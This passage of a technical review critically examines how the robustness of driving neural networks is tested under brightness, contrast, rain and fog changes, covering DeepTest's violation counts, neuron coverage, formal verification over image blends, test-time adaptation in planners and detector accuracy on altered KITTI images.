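If 0.06 is Chauffeur's RMSE, its MSE is 0.06² = 0.0036. With λ = 5, the squared error may be up to 0.018, which allows a steering error of about 3.4° rather than 13.7°. The tolerance depends on which number Tian and colleagues put into the rule, and the files listed in the published code include no script that applies it. Ul Haq and colleagues take angles above 3° in the Udacity data to indicate real bends, so an error of 3.4° could mean missing a gentle bend. An error of 13.7° is more than half of the car's maximum steering angle.

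The filter's strictness also depends on whether it uses RMSEs or MSEs. If all the figures are RMSEs, ε = 0.03 allows Chauffeur's typical error to rise from 1.5° to about 2.3° before the filter excludes a setting. If the filter used true MSEs, the error could rise to about 4.6°, and many more settings would pass.

The conversion to degrees is also uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues followed Tian and colleagues in reading a label of 1 as 25°, but they couldn't find the unit documented. The published code copies its labels from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" without dividing them by 25. If those values are in radians, an error of 0.548 is about 31° at the steering wheel. A steering wheel usually turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the error at the front wheels would be only about 2°.

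When Ul Haq and colleagues ran Chauffeur on the Udacity test images, they got an RMSE of 0.092, not 0.058. They attributed the difference to the many small details that affect such networks. Because the rule multiplies the measured error by λ, a team that measured the higher error would allow larger errors and count fewer violations, even with the same λ.

### How many errors did DeepTest count?

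With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 violations:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | none | 43 |
| Other simple changes | 24 | 85 | 34 | 143 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

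Almost two thirds of the violations come from Rambo in fog. Brightness, contrast and rain together account for 928, or about 15%. Only 741 of DeepTest's "thousands of erroneous behaviors" occurred in rain. This figure is easy to get wrong because the paper's text swaps the rain and fog totals, giving 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog. The tables are right, since the rain counts for the three networks add up to 741.

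Chauffeur has three times as many brightness violations as Epoch, even though Chauffeur equalises its images and Epoch has no such protection. Clipping could be the reason, since equalisation can't restore a lane marking once the marking and the road have both been clipped to 255. Epoch's lower count could also reflect its wider tolerance, and the filter may have removed the settings that hurt it most. The counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

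Rambo's count for rain may also be low because subtracting one frame from the next removed much of the rain before it reached the network. This would happen if the Photoshop streaks stayed in the same place from frame to frame. Real rain moves, so it wouldn't cancel out this way.

All these counts depend heavily on λ. The tolerances below are for Chauffeur, taking the MSE of 0.06 at face value, while the counts cover all three networks:

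| λ | Chauffeur's tolerance | Rain | Fog | Simple changes (ε = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 6,133 | 9,018 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 2,650 | 6,503 | 6,778 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 1,483 | 5,452 | 2,414 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 741 | 4,448 | 330 |
| 7 | 16.2° | 287 | 3,732 | 89 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 63 | 2,801 | 3 |

As λ rises from 1 to 10, the number of errors counted falls by 99% for rain and almost to zero for simple changes, but by only about 70% for fog. Most of the errors in rain were therefore moderate, while many of those in fog were very large. Tian and colleagues chose λ to balance false alarms against missed errors. They didn't base it on how large a steering error is safe, so λ = 5 doesn't necessarily separate safe steering from unsafe steering.

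(One entry in the full table is probably a misprint. For simple changes at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05, it gives 4,884, although the neighbouring values for λ = 3 and λ = 5 are 3,376 and 641. The fog count in the next column is also 4,884, so somebody may have copied it across by mistake.)

Tian and colleagues also checked the violations by hand and judged 130 of the 6,339 (2%) to be false positives, meaning that the steering was safe. The share varied widely. For rain, they found 12 false positives among Chauffeur's 650 violations, none among Epoch's 64 and 11 among Rambo's 27, or about 40%. They acknowledge that this kind of check is subjective, and no outside reviewers took part. They also didn't look for false negatives, which are unsafe outputs within the tolerance, and there could be many because the tolerance was as wide as 13.7°.

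### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of images tested. Without one, we can't tell whether 97 brightness violations are a lot.

Chauffeur's violation rate for brightness depends on how many of the ten brightness settings passed the filter, which Tian and colleagues don't report. If the count comes from the 70,000 altered images and all ten settings passed, each network had 10,000 brightened images (1,000 frames at ten settings), and Chauffeur's 97 violations were about 1% of them. If only one setting passed, the violations came from 1,000 images, and the rate was almost 10%.

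DeepTest doesn't give the number of rainy images. Rambo had 4,112 violations in fog, so there must have been at least that many foggy images. If there were as many rainy images as foggy ones, Chauffeur failed on at most 16% of the rainy images and Rambo on fewer than 1%.

The violations aren't independent either. At 20 frames per second, 650 frames last about 32 seconds, so a single difficult stretch of road could account for all of Chauffeur's rain violations. This is more likely because each of Chauffeur's outputs depends on the previous 100 frames. Pei and colleagues had already warned that the number of failures is a poor measure of a test's quality, because tiny changes to one image that causes a failure can produce many more failures with the same cause.

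Tian and colleagues also report Epoch's average error, which accounts for the number of images tested. Its "MSE" was 0.10 on the original images, 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog. If these are RMSEs, the typical error rose from 2.5° to about 3.3° in rain, using the paper's scaling. This increase is modest, and it is more informative about Epoch's performance in artificial rain than the count of 64. The paper doesn't give the average error in rain for Chauffeur or Rambo.

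Tian and colleagues describe many of the errors as potentially fatal, but a wrong steering angle on one recorded frame isn't enough to establish that without a closed-loop test.

### Does retraining on artificial rain help?

Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch to see whether the altered images could also make it more robust. They added rain and fog to frames from one Udacity drive, put a random 66% of the altered frames into the training data, and tested the network on the other 34% and the clean versions of those frames.

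| Test images | "MSE" before | "MSE" after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The error on rain images fell by 46%, or by about 71% if we square both values to convert them from RMSE to MSE. But the frames were split randomly between training and test sets, so the network could do well by memorising the drive. Consecutive frames are a twentieth of a second apart and look almost the same. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame were also test frames is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. So about 88% of test frames had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, with the same kind of rain and almost the same steering angle.

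Epoch's results after retraining hint that it memorised the road. It steered better in artificial rain than on clean images, with an error of 0.07 against 0.09, although rain adds no useful information. But if it had only memorised which angle went with which piece of road, its error on the clean frames should also have fallen a lot, and it barely changed. The network probably learned something about handling this particular rain overlay, helped by having seen most of the road before. To find out how much it had learned about rain, Tian and colleagues would have needed to hold back an entire drive and test the network on it with a different kind of rain.

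### Does neuron coverage help to find errors?

The argument for neuron coverage starts from a problem with testing neural networks like ordinary software. Running every line of a network's code doesn't test what the network has learned, because that is in the weights. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran all the code in their driving networks but activated less than 4% of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75.

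Pei and colleagues also gave reasons to think that it is better to count neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two images of different digits shared on average about 46 of roughly 84 active neurons, while two images of the same digit shared 74, so different inputs do use different parts of the network. When DeepXplore searched for images that raised coverage as well as causing disagreements, it found fewer disagreements (776 against 871 in one run), but Pei and colleagues considered them more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixel values differed from the original image, so the result shows that the images changed more, but not necessarily that they revealed a wider range of faults.

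*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. The comparison is imperfect because a bug in a statement that never runs can't show up in any test, whereas every neuron does its calculation for every image, and one that stays just below the threshold can still affect the output. Activating a neuron once is also weak evidence of how it behaves in combination with thousands of others.

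Full neuron coverage can be easy to reach. DeepXplore started from 12 driving frames and, in about ten seconds, activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the DAVE-2 variants. Images based on 12 frames are unlikely to test a steering network thoroughly.

DeepTest provides little evidence that coverage is a useful measure for testing. It reports the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three results are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with thousands of frames, but the last two correlations are very weak. Even a strong correlation with steering angle would not show that coverage helps find errors. One of Rambo's three parts reached 97% coverage with 100 ordinary frames, before DeepTest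 altered any images, yet Rambo later failed on thousands of foggy images.

The greedy search seems to find many errors. It generated 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the violations in the table come from these images, the violation rates are 35%, 29% and 77%. However, the search also shifts, shears and rotates images, sometimes several times, and Tian and colleagues didn't filter the results, so the correct steering angle may have changed in many of them. DeepTest also didn't compare this search with one that combined changes at random and ignored coverage, so we can't tell whether coverage contributed anything.

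Later researchers tested the link more directly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. In the best-known criticism, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) deliberately generated tests with higher neuron coverage and found that these exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also questions whether raising coverage is a meaningful goal and adds that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method works.

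Some researchers responded by refining the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of these versions. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside that range. The second seems better suited to rain or glare, since such outputs may indicate that an image is unlike the training data, but they don't necessarily lead to a wrong steering angle.

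Coverage has still remained popular. According to *RobOT* (2021), most methods for testing deep learning still relied on neuron coverage or a variant of it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that calculates six such measures and presented it as a way to judge whether a test set is adequate. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still relies on the comparison with program code. It is reasonable to use coverage to check a test set's variety, because if most of a network stays inactive, the images are probably too alike, and a coverage tool can detect this easily. There is little support for the stronger claim that raising coverage uncovers more errors.

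The dispute over coverage matters less for the brightness, contrast and rain results, because Tian and colleagues produced those images with fixed settings and overlays and did not use coverage to decide which outputs broke the rule. Of the 6,339 violations, only the 820 from the greedy search depend on coverage.

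## What have later tests on recorded images shown about steering networks?

DeepTest used a Photoshop overlay for rain and tested each kind of change at ten settings, so it did not show what a network does at the settings in between. Some later researchers made the weather more realistic or graded it more carefully, while others tried to cover every setting in a range. Most kept DeepTest's basic procedure of altering an image and measuring how much the output changes.

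### Generated rain and snow

DeepRoad tested three networks from Udacity's challenge on sunny driving images and on rainy and snowy versions that its GAN produced. It reported thousands of inconsistencies, which it defined as cases where a network's steering angles for the original image and the altered version differed by more than a set number of degrees.

DeepRoad's rule is a true metamorphic relation, unlike DeepTest's. It ignores the human driver's angle, so an error already present in sunshine doesn't count against the network in rain. But a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every test, so DeepRoad measures sensitivity to weather, not steering quality.

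Some of the inconsistencies may also come from roads that the generator distorted, and "thousands" is a count without a failure rate, like DeepTest's.

DeepRoad also compares each incoming image with the network's training images and rejects it if the difference is too large. This could warn a driver before the network fails, but the network doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong.

### Which images are fragile?

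In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) studied which individual images a network is likely to get wrong when the weather changes. Tian and Ray had both worked on DeepTest, which used Udacity's road footage. For this study, they and Zhong used images recorded on three artificial tracks in the Udacity simulator, with 37,888 for training and 9,427 for evaluation. They tested the networks Epoch, Chauffeur and DAVE-2.

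Zhong and colleagues used Automold, a library of road effects, to make 50 altered copies of each image, half with heavy rain and half with fog, at random strengths. The network then steered on all 51 versions. They called an image weak if fewer than 75% of the outputs were within a tolerance, which means at least 13 errors. They based the tolerance on DeepTest's rule, with λ = 3.

Among the images that Epoch handled correctly when clean, 45.8% were weak. A good result on a clean frame was therefore poor evidence that Epoch would handle the same frame correctly in bad weather. However, the measure combines rain and fog, so an image that Epoch handles correctly in every rainy copy but no foggy one scores 26 out of 51 and counts as weak. Fog could therefore account for most of the 45.8%. It also caused far more violations than rain in DeepTest.

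To predict which images are weak, Zhong and colleagues used the numbers in the steering network's second-to-last layer, which summarise what it has extracted from the image. They trained a small second network to label each summary as weak or robust. In a car, this would need only the current image, with no altered copies. The shares below follow from their published hits, false alarms and scores:

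| Network | Images that are weak | Flagged images that really are weak | Weak images that the predictor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | about 17% | 50% | 36% |
| DAVE-2 | about 23% | 68% | 45% |
| Epoch | about 59% | 80% | 78% |

When the predictor flags a DAVE-2 image as weak, it is nearly three times as likely to be right as a random guess, so the network's internal state carries some information about fragility. But the predictor misses more than half of DAVE-2's weak images and almost two thirds of Chauffeur's. It does best on Epoch, where a random guess would already be right 59% of the time. It may also have learned to recognise the difficult bends on these tracks, which wouldn't help on a new road.

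The first column doesn't rank the networks fairly, because the tolerance again depends on each network's own error on clean images.

### Is brightness worse than blur or noise?

Since DeepTest, the settings for different image changes have had no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether β = 50 is a bigger change than a blur of three pixels. Shen, Zheng and colleagues tried to create a common scale in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, a study led from the University of Maryland.

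The researchers mainly used NVIDIA's steering design and trained it on real driving images from the Audi, Honda, Waymo and SullyChen datasets. Waymo's has no steering angles, so the network trained on it predicted the car's rate of turn instead. They then altered the images in nine ways: by adding blur, noise or lens distortion, or by changing the red, green or blue channel, hue, saturation or value. They didn't test rain or a separate contrast change.

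Value, the largest of a pixel's three colour numbers, is the closest of the nine to brightness. The formulas are:

darker: new value = α × 10 + (1 − α) × old value

lighter: new value = α × 255 + (1 − α) × old value

The strength α takes the values 0.02, 0.2, 0.5, 0.65 and 1. At α = 0.5, grey pixels of 20, 60, 120 and 200 become 15, 35, 65 and 105 in the darker version, and about 138, 158, 188 and 228 in the lighter one. No values clip, but the difference between any two pixels halves, so the image loses contrast as well as changing brightness. At α = 1, all differences in value disappear. A network that fails on these images may therefore be reacting to the loss of contrast rather than the change in brightness.

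Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as the common scale. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into a list of features, and the FID measures how far the features of the altered set, taken together, are from those of the clean set. They plotted the loss of steering accuracy against the FID for each kind of change. A steeper curve means the network loses more accuracy for the same amount of visible change.

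Their accuracy score is the share of images with a steering error below a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75. For example, an error of 5 is below four of the six thresholds, so it scores 67%.

The curve was steepest for value and flattest for blur and noise. Darkening and lightening also had different effects at the same FID, so a test that only brightens images, as DeepTest's fixed settings did, can't replace one that darkens them.

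The ranking depends on how severity is measured, though. If the photograph network happens to react strongly to noise and weakly to darkness, noise gets a large FID and its curve looks flat, regardless of how the steering network responds. Shen and colleagues also tried the plain distance between pixel values and preferred the FID partly because it separated the curves more. Greater separation makes it easier to choose test levels, but it isn't evidence that the FID measures severity correctly. The safer conclusion is that steering networks can be very sensitive to changes in brightness that barely alter what a picture shows.

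### Does training on altered images help?

Shen and colleagues used these levels to train more robust networks, in two stages:

1. For each of the nine changes, find the level at which the current network steers worst.
2. Add those nine altered sets to the clean images, train for a while, then look for the worst levels again.
3. After enough rounds, train briefly on clean images alone, and stop if the overall score on clean and altered images starts to fall.

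The first stage, steps 1 and 2, resembles adversarial training, where a network learns from inputs designed to make it fail, except that the search covers a short list of levels and needs no calculus.

Their full method also gives the network a fourth input channel, computed with a Fourier transform, which shows how much fine and coarse detail the image contains.

They compared this with adding all the altered images at once, and with AugMix, a general method that blends several altered copies of a picture. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the SullyChen images, in points, relative to an ordinary network. "Unseen" changes, such as snow, fog, frost and motion blur, were absent from training.

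| Training | Clean | Single changes | Combined changes | Unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Worst levels only | +0.9 | +20.7 | +17.7 | +9.1 |
| Worst levels and extra channel | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

Most of the gain on single changes comes simply from training the network on altered images. Choosing the worst levels adds almost six points on combined changes but only about one on unseen changes, where the extra channel helps more.

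When Shen and colleagues trained with changes in value (brightness) alone, accuracy on unseen changes rose by only 1.6 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.3 points. Training on darker and lighter images helped very little with snow or fog, so robustness to brightness is weak evidence of robustness to weather.

These gains may be overstated. For most of the collections, Shen and colleagues randomly split the frames into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 20:1:2, which repeats the flaw in DeepTest's retraining experiment. The chance that a test frame had no neighbouring frame in the training set is (3/23)², or under 2%. In the Audi set, neighbouring frames are a fifteenth of a second apart.

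The results fit this worry to some extent. On unseen changes, the error fell by 61% for Audi (15 frames per second), about 38% for SullyChen (five) and 19% to 27% for the two Honda sets (one). But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the error still fell by 47% for Waymo, which comes with its own split, so memorising the road can't be the whole explanation.

### Checking every setting

All of these studies test only a sample of the possible changes to an image. A network that steers well at β = 50 and β = 60 will probably steer well at 55, but the tests don't guarantee it. VeriVis, a 2017 tool by the same four people as DeepXplore, avoids this problem for simple changes by testing every possible result.

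Every brightness setting in a range can be checked because pixel values are stored as whole numbers. Adding 55.2 to every pixel gives the same stored image as adding 55, so the settings from β = 10 to β = 100 produce only 91 different images of a given frame. DeepTest tried ten of them. If the network steers acceptably on all 91, no brightness setting in that range can make it fail on that frame.

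As the contrast gain α rises from 1 to 3, a pixel with value 20 reaches 60 in 40 steps of one, while a pixel with value 200 reaches 255 in 55 steps and stays there. The image changes only when at least one pixel takes a step. The steps for all 256 possible pixel values add up to 21,675, so there are at most 21,676 different images, however finely α varies, and a computer can run a small steering network on all of them.

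The method produces a proof without any knowledge of the network's internals, but each proof covers only one frame. It also works only for changes defined by a formula with one or two settings, which rules out realistic rain.

### Proof over a blend of two images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, extended the idea of proof to fog, night and low sun. They worked in the CARLA simulator, which can render the same view from the same spot in clear weather and in fog. Between the two pictures they defined a continuous range:

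image(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it has the full disturbance. The pixel values are not rounded to whole numbers before the network receives them, so there is no short list of distinct images to test.

Ghalan and colleagues used bound propagation instead. The program takes a range of s and calculates, layer by layer, limits that the network's values can't exceed. Most units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The program replaces this bent function with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it, so the final limits on the steering angle can be too wide but never too narrow. Shorter ranges give tighter limits, so they cut the range of s into 16 pieces and used the worst result. With only four pieces, one of the limits was 7% over the tolerance.

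They based their tolerance of 0.84° on the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At the test speed of 20 mph, a constant steering error of 0.84° takes the car across that space in 1.85 seconds. They compared 0.84° with the average shift in steering along the whole route, because brief errors in opposite directions often cancel out. They chose 1.85 seconds by watching when cars left the lane on the first road, a highway, and kept it for the second, an urban arterial road.

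For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one small network on clear images and another on all the conditions, and they also drove every network in the simulator. Excluding the clear-weather cases, which don't really test the calculation, it agreed with the driving in all six cases on the highway and in four of six on the arterial road. The highway agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the 1.85 seconds came from that road, although they report that somewhat different values would give the same results.

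In the two cases that disagreed, the network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night on the arterial road, but the calculation did not certify it. The proof allows s to differ at each of 133 points along the route, and some patterns of thick and thin fog pushed the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance. The simulator applied the same fog everywhere. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to be thick exactly where it does the most harm.

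On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average error was larger at some strengths between the tested ones than at full strength. In fog, the error was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41. Under low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would have been certified in both conditions if the error had been calculated only at full strength.

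Ghalan and colleagues say these peaks explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But they drove those laps at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, so a peak at 0.41 can't have caused the failures. More likely, there was a large error at one part of the road that the average doesn't show. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues say this is their next step.

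Blending a clear image with a foggy one also differs from thinning the fog. In the usual formula, a share t of an object's light reaches the camera, and the rest of what the camera sees is grey. Suppose full fog lets through 50% of the light from a nearby car and 1% from a distant one. Fog of half the density lets through the square root of each share, or 71% and 10%. A half-and-half blend lets through 75% and about 50%, so the distant car is clearly visible. The proof therefore doesn't cover every density of fog, even though it covers every blend.

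Ghalan and colleagues had tried that fog formula first. Its pictures matched CARLA's fog well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area. Yet the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they dropped the formula. Formulas for night failed in the same way. CARLA's fog is itself artificial, so we can't tell from this comparison which version is closer to real fog. But the result does undermine the common assumption that an effect which looks right to people will affect a network in the right way. DeepTest's overlays and most streak filters depend on that assumption.

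They left out rain, which no proof of this kind yet covers, because CARLA places raindrops at random. Two renders of the same spot would differ in where the drops are as well as in how much rain there is, and blending a rainy frame with a clear one would only fade that one set of drops in and out.

### Current planners

Many newer end-to-end systems are planners. They take images from several cameras and output the path the car should follow over the next few seconds, rather than a steering angle. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested six planners on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Their main score, the L2 error, is the distance in metres between the planned position and where the human driver went, averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

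The image alterations came from imagecorruptions, a library that repackages those of ImageNet-C, so "brightness" makes images brighter and "contrast" lowers their contrast. Brightness and fog were set to level 5, the strongest. The severity of the contrast alteration rose over ten frames and fell over the next ten.

They also tested a remedy called test-time adaptation, in which the planner keeps adjusting itself while it runs, without labels. At each step, the program looks for a small change that raises the planner's confidence in the objects it detects and brings its earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car is now. It keeps the change only if the position prediction improves. Based on the published parameter counts, the method adjusts about 0.01% of a planner's parameters on average, and the adjustment takes about 20 milliseconds per frame.

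The table gives the L2 error in metres, with the figures before and after adaptation:

| Planner | Clean | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 4.06 → 3.76 | 5.77 → 3.78 | 6.82 → 5.65 |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 1.03 → 1.00 | 1.24 → 1.14 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| SparseDrive | not comparable | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
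| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.63 | not tested |

(SparseDrive's published clean score covers a different selection of frames. The contrast results for DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive are also nearly the same, down to every collision figure, which is odd for two planners that differ so much under brightness. One may be a copying error.)

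Before adaptation, strong brightening increased the error of UniAD, DistillDrive and CoIRL-AD by less than 6%, but that of ST-P3 by 24% and that of DiffusionDrive by 32%. Reducing contrast increased error more for every planner with comparable figures, even though many of the reduced-contrast frames were below the strongest level. It added 32% to UniAD's error and more than doubled ST-P3's, so brightness and contrast need separate tests.

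Small distances can still matter. Fang and colleagues also checked how often the planned path would have hit something. For DiffusionDrive, brightening the images raised this rate from 0.08% to 0.20%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.13%.

Adaptation looks better in the summary percentages than in the errors measured in metres. Fang and colleagues report the share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovers, which averages 57.6% for fog and 24.7% for brightness. When little accuracy was lost, a tiny improvement can be a large share of it. CoIRL-AD's "91.1% recovery" in fog, for example, is an improvement of about one centimetre. ST-P3's error in fog fell substantially, from 5.77 to 3.78 metres, but ST-P3 was by far the least accurate planner to begin with.

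Testing this remedy on recordings has a deeper problem, because the adaptation learns from where the car went, and in nuScenes a competent human was driving. Each frame gives the planner information about good driving that it wouldn't have if it were in control. A planner that drifted left and then checked its prediction against its own drift might find nothing to correct. Fang and colleagues also ran five planners in closed loop on ten simulated routes, and adaptation raised the driving score of all five. But they tested images with added random noise, not changes in brightness, contrast or fog, and where several configurations were available, the team reported the one with the best score.

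## How much accuracy do object classifiers and car detectors lose on altered KITTI images?

A short search found no studies that trained an image classifier on KITTI and tested it under changes in brightness, contrast and rain, so most of the evidence comes from detectors. The closest substitute for a KITTI classifier is a set of networks that Diet and colleagues trained on American street scenes and tested on KITTI.

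These studies start from very different scores on clean images, so the relative drop (the loss divided by the clean score) is often more useful than the loss in points. For example, a detector that falls from 50% AP to 40% has lost 10 points, a relative drop of 20%.

### Classifying cut-out cars and pedestrians

Diet and colleagues took their training images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes from several US cities. They cut out about 25,000 objects in seven classes and scaled each crop to 256 × 256 pixels. They left out objects less than 30 pixels wide and most partly hidden ones, so the task was easier than a detector's. One set of networks classified the object and another placed a box around it.

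KITTI and BDD100K define only cars and pedestrians in the same way, so the KITTI test used 1,000 cars and 517 pedestrians. For rain and fog, Diet and colleagues ran imgaug's filters on their BDD100K test crops. For real bad weather, they used Canadian recordings made mostly in snow. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three network designs:

| Test images | Accuracy on matching clean crops | Accuracy on test images | Relative drop | Average IoU of boxes (0.858 on clean crops) |
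|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 95.1% | 96.5% | none | 0.832 |
| Real bad weather | 95.1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 0.815 |
| Light fog | 94.8% | 91.2% | 3.8% | 0.836 |
| Heavy fog | 94.8% | 83.0% | 12.4% | 0.784 |
| Light rain | 94.8% | 85.0% | 10.3% | 0.823 |
| Heavy rain | 94.8% | 72.9% | 23.1% | 0.769 |

(The first two rows have a different clean score because they cover only two classes.)

Moving to a new camera and a German city did not reduce classification accuracy, while heavy artificial rain removed almost a quarter of it. However, KITTI's images may be easier to classify, which could hide a real loss from the change of camera. They are mostly sunny, while BDD100K includes night and bad weather, and Diet and colleagues note that detection rates are commonly higher on KITTI. A classifier trained on KITTI crops would give a better idea of how high the score should be.

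The predicted boxes were slightly less accurate on KITTI. Some of that drop could come from KITTI's annotators drawing boxes a little differently, which would lower the IoU even if the network found the car correctly.

The rain results are easier to interpret because the clean and rainy crops show the same objects, but it is less clear how well they apply to real rain. Imgaug's light rain caused a 10% drop even though 1,896 of the training crops, about 7.5%, came from rainy scenes. Perhaps that was too few, or perhaps the filter's streaks look nothing like the rain in BDD100K. A separate score for the 357 test crops from rainy scenes would help decide between these explanations, but Diet and colleagues don't give one. They also added the streaks after enlarging the crops, so the streaks are the same size on distant and nearby cars.

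They conclude from all three designs together that heavy rain harms classification more than box placement, and that heavy fog does the opposite. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, heavy rain was worse than heavy fog for both tasks.

In heavy rain, ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy fell by 22 points, but its confidence fell by roughly as much. The average gap between the two grew only from about 1 point to 3, so the rest of a car's software could in principle use the lower confidence to give the network's labels less weight. Combining five separately trained copies of the network raised accuracy in heavy rain to 77.5% and reduced the gap to about 1 point.

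The closest evidence on how brightness affects classifiers comes from German traffic signs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divides photographs of the ten most common signs into dark and bright groups. Ordinary classifiers reach only about 50% accuracy when the lighting changes between groups, and training with a learned dark-to-bright conversion improves accuracy by 10 to 20%. The dark signs were photographed at night, so the difference between the groups isn't purely photometric.

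### Detectors in rain and darkness

Volk and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on KITTI with the depth-based rain described earlier. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. YOLOv3 is faster because it predicts all its boxes in a single pass. Volk and colleagues trained both on 6,800 KITTI images and kept 468 for testing. They counted a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box was above 0.7, and they scored all of KITTI's labels together, including rare ones such as trams, so the scores on clean images are well below those on KITTI's public rankings.

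They combined nine rain rates, five angles of fall and eight brightness levels to make 360 combinations, and also added the windscreen drops.

| Detector | AP on clean images | Average over the altered images | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50.4% | 41.5% | 52.7% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 48.4% | 33.7% | 48.1% | 0.2% |

The averages correspond to relative drops of 18% for Faster R-CNN and 30% for YOLOv3, but they depend on the choice of settings. They give rain at 80 mm per hour the same weight as rain at 10 mm per hour, although the lighter rain is far more common on real roads.

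Both detectors did worst at 80 mm of rain per hour and 25% brightness, where they found almost nothing. At that brightness, a pixel with a value of 60, such as one in a shaded part of a car, falls to 15.

Volk and colleagues report that, of the brightness changes, only darkening did harm, although doubling the brightness clips every pixel value above 127. They also found that difficult cases occurred only in rain heavier than 30 mm per hour. Faster R-CNN's best score on altered images was two points above its clean score, which could be chance with only 468 images. Darkness and rain together can disable these detectors, but we don't know how much of the damage each does alone, because the paper shows the full results only as a surface plot and doesn't list the AP for darkening without rain.

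Running all 360 combinations in this grid on all 468 test images means processing about 168,000 images, and adding five levels of contrast would multiply that by five. To reduce the number of tests, *TestifAI* (2026) proposes testing the alterations singly and in pairs, then training a second model on those results to predict what happens when three or more occur together.

### Rain at set rates, without the darkness

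Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, also added rain to KITTI, but restored each image's average brightness afterwards, reasoning that a camera lengthens its exposure under a dark sky. Their results therefore show the effect of streaks and haze with most of the darkening removed, and complement those of Volk and colleagues.

The share of an object's light that gets through the haze is:

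share = e^(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d)

R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, and d is the distance, which must be in kilometres for the formula to give sensible values. At 200 mm per hour, about 90% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, but only 58% from a car 50 metres away. The effect of streaks is less predictable than that of this haze, because a streak may cross a small car or miss it.

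Halder and colleagues ran six pretrained detectors on about 7,480 KITTI images at seven rain rates from 1 to 200 mm per hour. They averaged AP for cars and pedestrians over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so a slightly misplaced box still counted at the lower thresholds.

At 200 mm of rain per hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clean score. R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN lost 25–30%, while Faster R-CNN and DSOD lost the least. Halder and colleagues show the losses at lower rates only in a plot, and call the effect of rain "chaotic" because the scores don't fall smoothly. In their separate test on 1,000 images, Faster R-CNN's score fell 5.5 points, from 60.9% at 100 mm per hour to 55.4% at 200.

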